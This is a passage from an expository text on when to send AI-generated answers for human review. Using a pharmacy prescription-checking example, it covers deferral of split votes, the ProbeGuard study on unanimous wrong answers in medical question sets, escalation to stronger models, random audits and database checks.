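| Misleading cases per 1,000 | Errors with a majority of five | Errors with deferral | Unanimous errors among those | Reviews per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
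| 0 | 64 | 20 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 163 | 80 | 61 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 262 | 140 | 120 | 3.3 |
| 100, always wrong | 164 | 119 | 102 | 7.5 |

With more misleading cases, deferral has a larger advantage over voting but also misses more errors. Deferral catches a misleading case only when an occasional right answer splits the vote, so it misses all 100 in the last row.

### Can software detect a wrong unanimous vote?

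Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested ProbeGuard on wrong answers that all samples agree on. They added it to existing software that answers medical questions with eight samples from one model. When the samples disagree, the software retrieves medical documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, the first eight samples agreed on 746 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

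ProbeGuard checks a unanimous answer in two ways. The first compares the reasons behind the votes, on the theory that samples based on real knowledge cite the same mechanism, while samples that share a misconception each invent their own justification. The software extracts the concluding sentences from each sample's explanation. A second model then estimates the probability eᵢⱼ that conclusion i implies conclusion j. The score is

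average of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ) over all pairs of samples,

which applies the two-way test from semantic entropy to the reasons instead of the answers. The score separated right from wrong unanimous answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA.

The second check looks for evidence against the answer:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for documents that could contradict the unanimous answer.
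2. The software retrieves up to eight documents.
3. All eight samples answer again with these documents in the prompt. The instructions tell the model to take the challenge seriously, but to change its answer only if the evidence justifies it.
4. The software records the share of samples that keep the original answer.

In one case, a patient who had spent a week in hospital after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight samples gave the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which is common outside hospitals. After the search retrieved documents on infections caught in hospital, all eight samples gave the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

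The challenge left most wrong answers unchanged. On MedQA, the majority answer changed in 14.0% of the cases where it was wrong and 4.2% of those where it was right, or about 14 errors caught, 86 missed and 27 false alarms. On two other sets of medical questions, up to 26.5% of wrong answers changed. The documents caused nearly all of the changes. The instruction to reconsider changed no majority by itself, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of wrong answers.

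Together, the two checks had an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous MedQA answers, where agreement can't distinguish right from wrong. The study's headline figure of 0.696 is for a different score that covers all MedQA questions and also uses the history of the votes across rounds. Agreement in the first round alone scored 0.677 on the same questions, so the history added little.

Wang and colleagues then used the Learn then Test method to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. With a limit of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering every unanimous question would also have met the limit, with an error rate of 13.4%, so the reduction to 9.0% is more informative than meeting the limit. Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, ProbeGuard would release 553 with about 50 errors, compared with about 74 errors in a random 553.

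A stricter limit of 10% required more calibration data and reduced coverage to 21.9% of the unanimous questions. The guarantee also applied only overall, and results were worse in emergency medicine, where 19.1% of the released answers were wrong, although this estimate rests on only 42 questions.

The search for contrary evidence added a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds the software took to answer. All the tests used models with about 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions, so the checks might work better or worse with current models and free-text answers.

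### Escalating to another model first

When a vote is split, the case can go to a stronger model before it reaches a person. Jung and colleagues built such a system to compare pairs of chatbot replies. It first prompts a cheap model up to five times, each time with example preferences to simulate a different human judge. If the simulated judges agree strongly enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it passes the pair to a stronger model, and if agreement is still too low with the strongest model, it declines to judge the pair. The system calibrates each model's threshold on 500 human judgments so that the accepted verdicts match the human majority at a chosen rate.

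GPT-4 matched the human majority on 77.8% of all pairs. With a target of 80% agreement, the system judged 77.6% of the pairs, matched the human majority on 80.2% of those, and cost 21.5% as much as using GPT-4 for everything. A version without GPT-4 reached 80.3% agreement at 12.6% of the cost, but judged only 68.3% of the pairs. The main benefit was the lower cost, since agreement rose only slightly. More votes also added little. With a target of 85%, going from one simulated judge to five raised the share of pairs judged from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost.

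Escalation helps only if the stronger model is right where the weaker one is wrong. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan point out in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) that this mostly happens on questions of medium difficulty, because the small model gets the easy ones right and both models fail on the hardest. On GSM8K, disagreement in meaning among ten samples identified the small model's errors well, with an AUROC of 0.871. Escalating the questions with the most disagreement was up to nine points more accurate than escalating the same number at random. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, escalation helped little because both models often lacked the knowledge to answer.

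The samples themselves can also make escalation a poor bargain. Suppose the system takes k samples from the small model, escalates a share r of the cases, and pays γ times as much for one call to the large model as for one small sample. The average cost per case is k + rγ, compared with γ for asking the large model every time. Escalation is cheaper only if

γ > k / (1 − r).

In the 1,000-case example, k is 5 and r is 0.382, so the stronger model would have to cost more than 8.1 times as much as the weaker one for deferral to save money. Claude Fable 5.2 costs only twice as much as Opus 5.5, so the pharmacy would save money by asking Fable about every prescription. A pharmacist's review costs $5, or 125 times as much as a 4-cent sample, so it is well worth buying five samples to decide which prescriptions need review.

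*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) supports starting with one good model instead of giving several an equal vote. Its system queries the strongest of a group of inexpensive models first, and queries the others only when that model is uncertain. This was more accurate than an equal vote on all four types of error tested. On three of them, it also beat GPT-6 Sol by 0.6 to 2.6 points, at 1.2% to 3.3% of the cost. On those three types, the system did best when the first model deferred to the others on 20% to 30% of cases. Accuracy fell when it deferred more often, probably because weaker models then decided cases that the strongest would have got right.

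Software can also escalate unanimous votes when the voters give conflicting reasons. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, sorts posts by whether at least four of five agents agree and by how similar their justifications are.

### Auditing a random share of unanimous answers

If the pharmacist sees only split votes, no one learns how often the unanimous answers are wrong. Medical laboratories face a similar problem with cervical smears that a technician reads as normal. US federal rules (eCFR) require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of these smears before reporting the results. The sample must be random and include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a severe precancerous change, the laboratory must also review that patient's normal smears from the previous five years.

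In the 1,000-case example, auditing 10% of the unanimous answers would take about 62 reviews and cover about six of the 61 errors. Because the reviewer also makes mistakes, the audit would prevent only about three errors, or one for roughly every 20 reviews. Reviewing split votes is a much better way to catch individual errors.

The audit is mainly useful for showing how often the unanimous answers are wrong, and why. Six errors in 62 reviews are consistent with a true error rate between about 4% and 20%. After ten batches of this size, the range would narrow to roughly 8% to 12%. An audit can also uncover recurring mistakes. If 12 of the unanimous errors in a batch involve the same pair of drugs, a 10% audit has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, which would alert the pharmacy to the pair.

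The pharmacy could also divide the answers into groups by the model's stated confidence and audit a sample from each. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests this approach in simulated audits of 8,000 multiple-choice questions, to see whether it lets people check fewer answers. An audit that takes more answers from some groups must weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers, or the overall estimate will be wrong.

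### Adding an outside check

A check that doesn't depend on the model can catch errors that the model repeats. For the pharmacy, it might be a lookup in a drug-interaction database, a call to the patient about other medicines, or a blood test for clotting. Software developers can run a program instead of asking a model whether it works.

Suppose a database lookup flags 70% of the wrong unanimous answers and 2% of the right ones, and the pharmacist reviews every flagged case. These rates are invented for illustration. The table compares this lookup with a search for contrary evidence that catches errors at the same rate as ProbeGuard's search did on MedQA. Both checks apply only to unanimous answers, and the pharmacist still errs on 5% of cases.

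| Policy | Reviews | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Defer split votes | 382 | 80 |
| Defer split votes and audit 10% of unanimous answers | 444 | 77 |
| Defer split votes and search for contrary evidence | 414 | 73 |
| Defer split votes and look up unanimous answers in a database | 436 | 40 |
| Review every case | 1,000 | 50 |

The database lookup halves the number of errors with only 54 more reviews. It also leads to fewer errors than reviewing every case, because the model makes fewer mistakes than this reviewer on easy prescriptions.

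The result depends on the database catching the errors that the model repeats. If the model misses an interaction because it is too new to be in the database, the lookup doesn't help. The lookup will also find no interaction if the patient's record omits the blood thinner, because it has only one drug to check. A call to the patient could reveal the missing drug.
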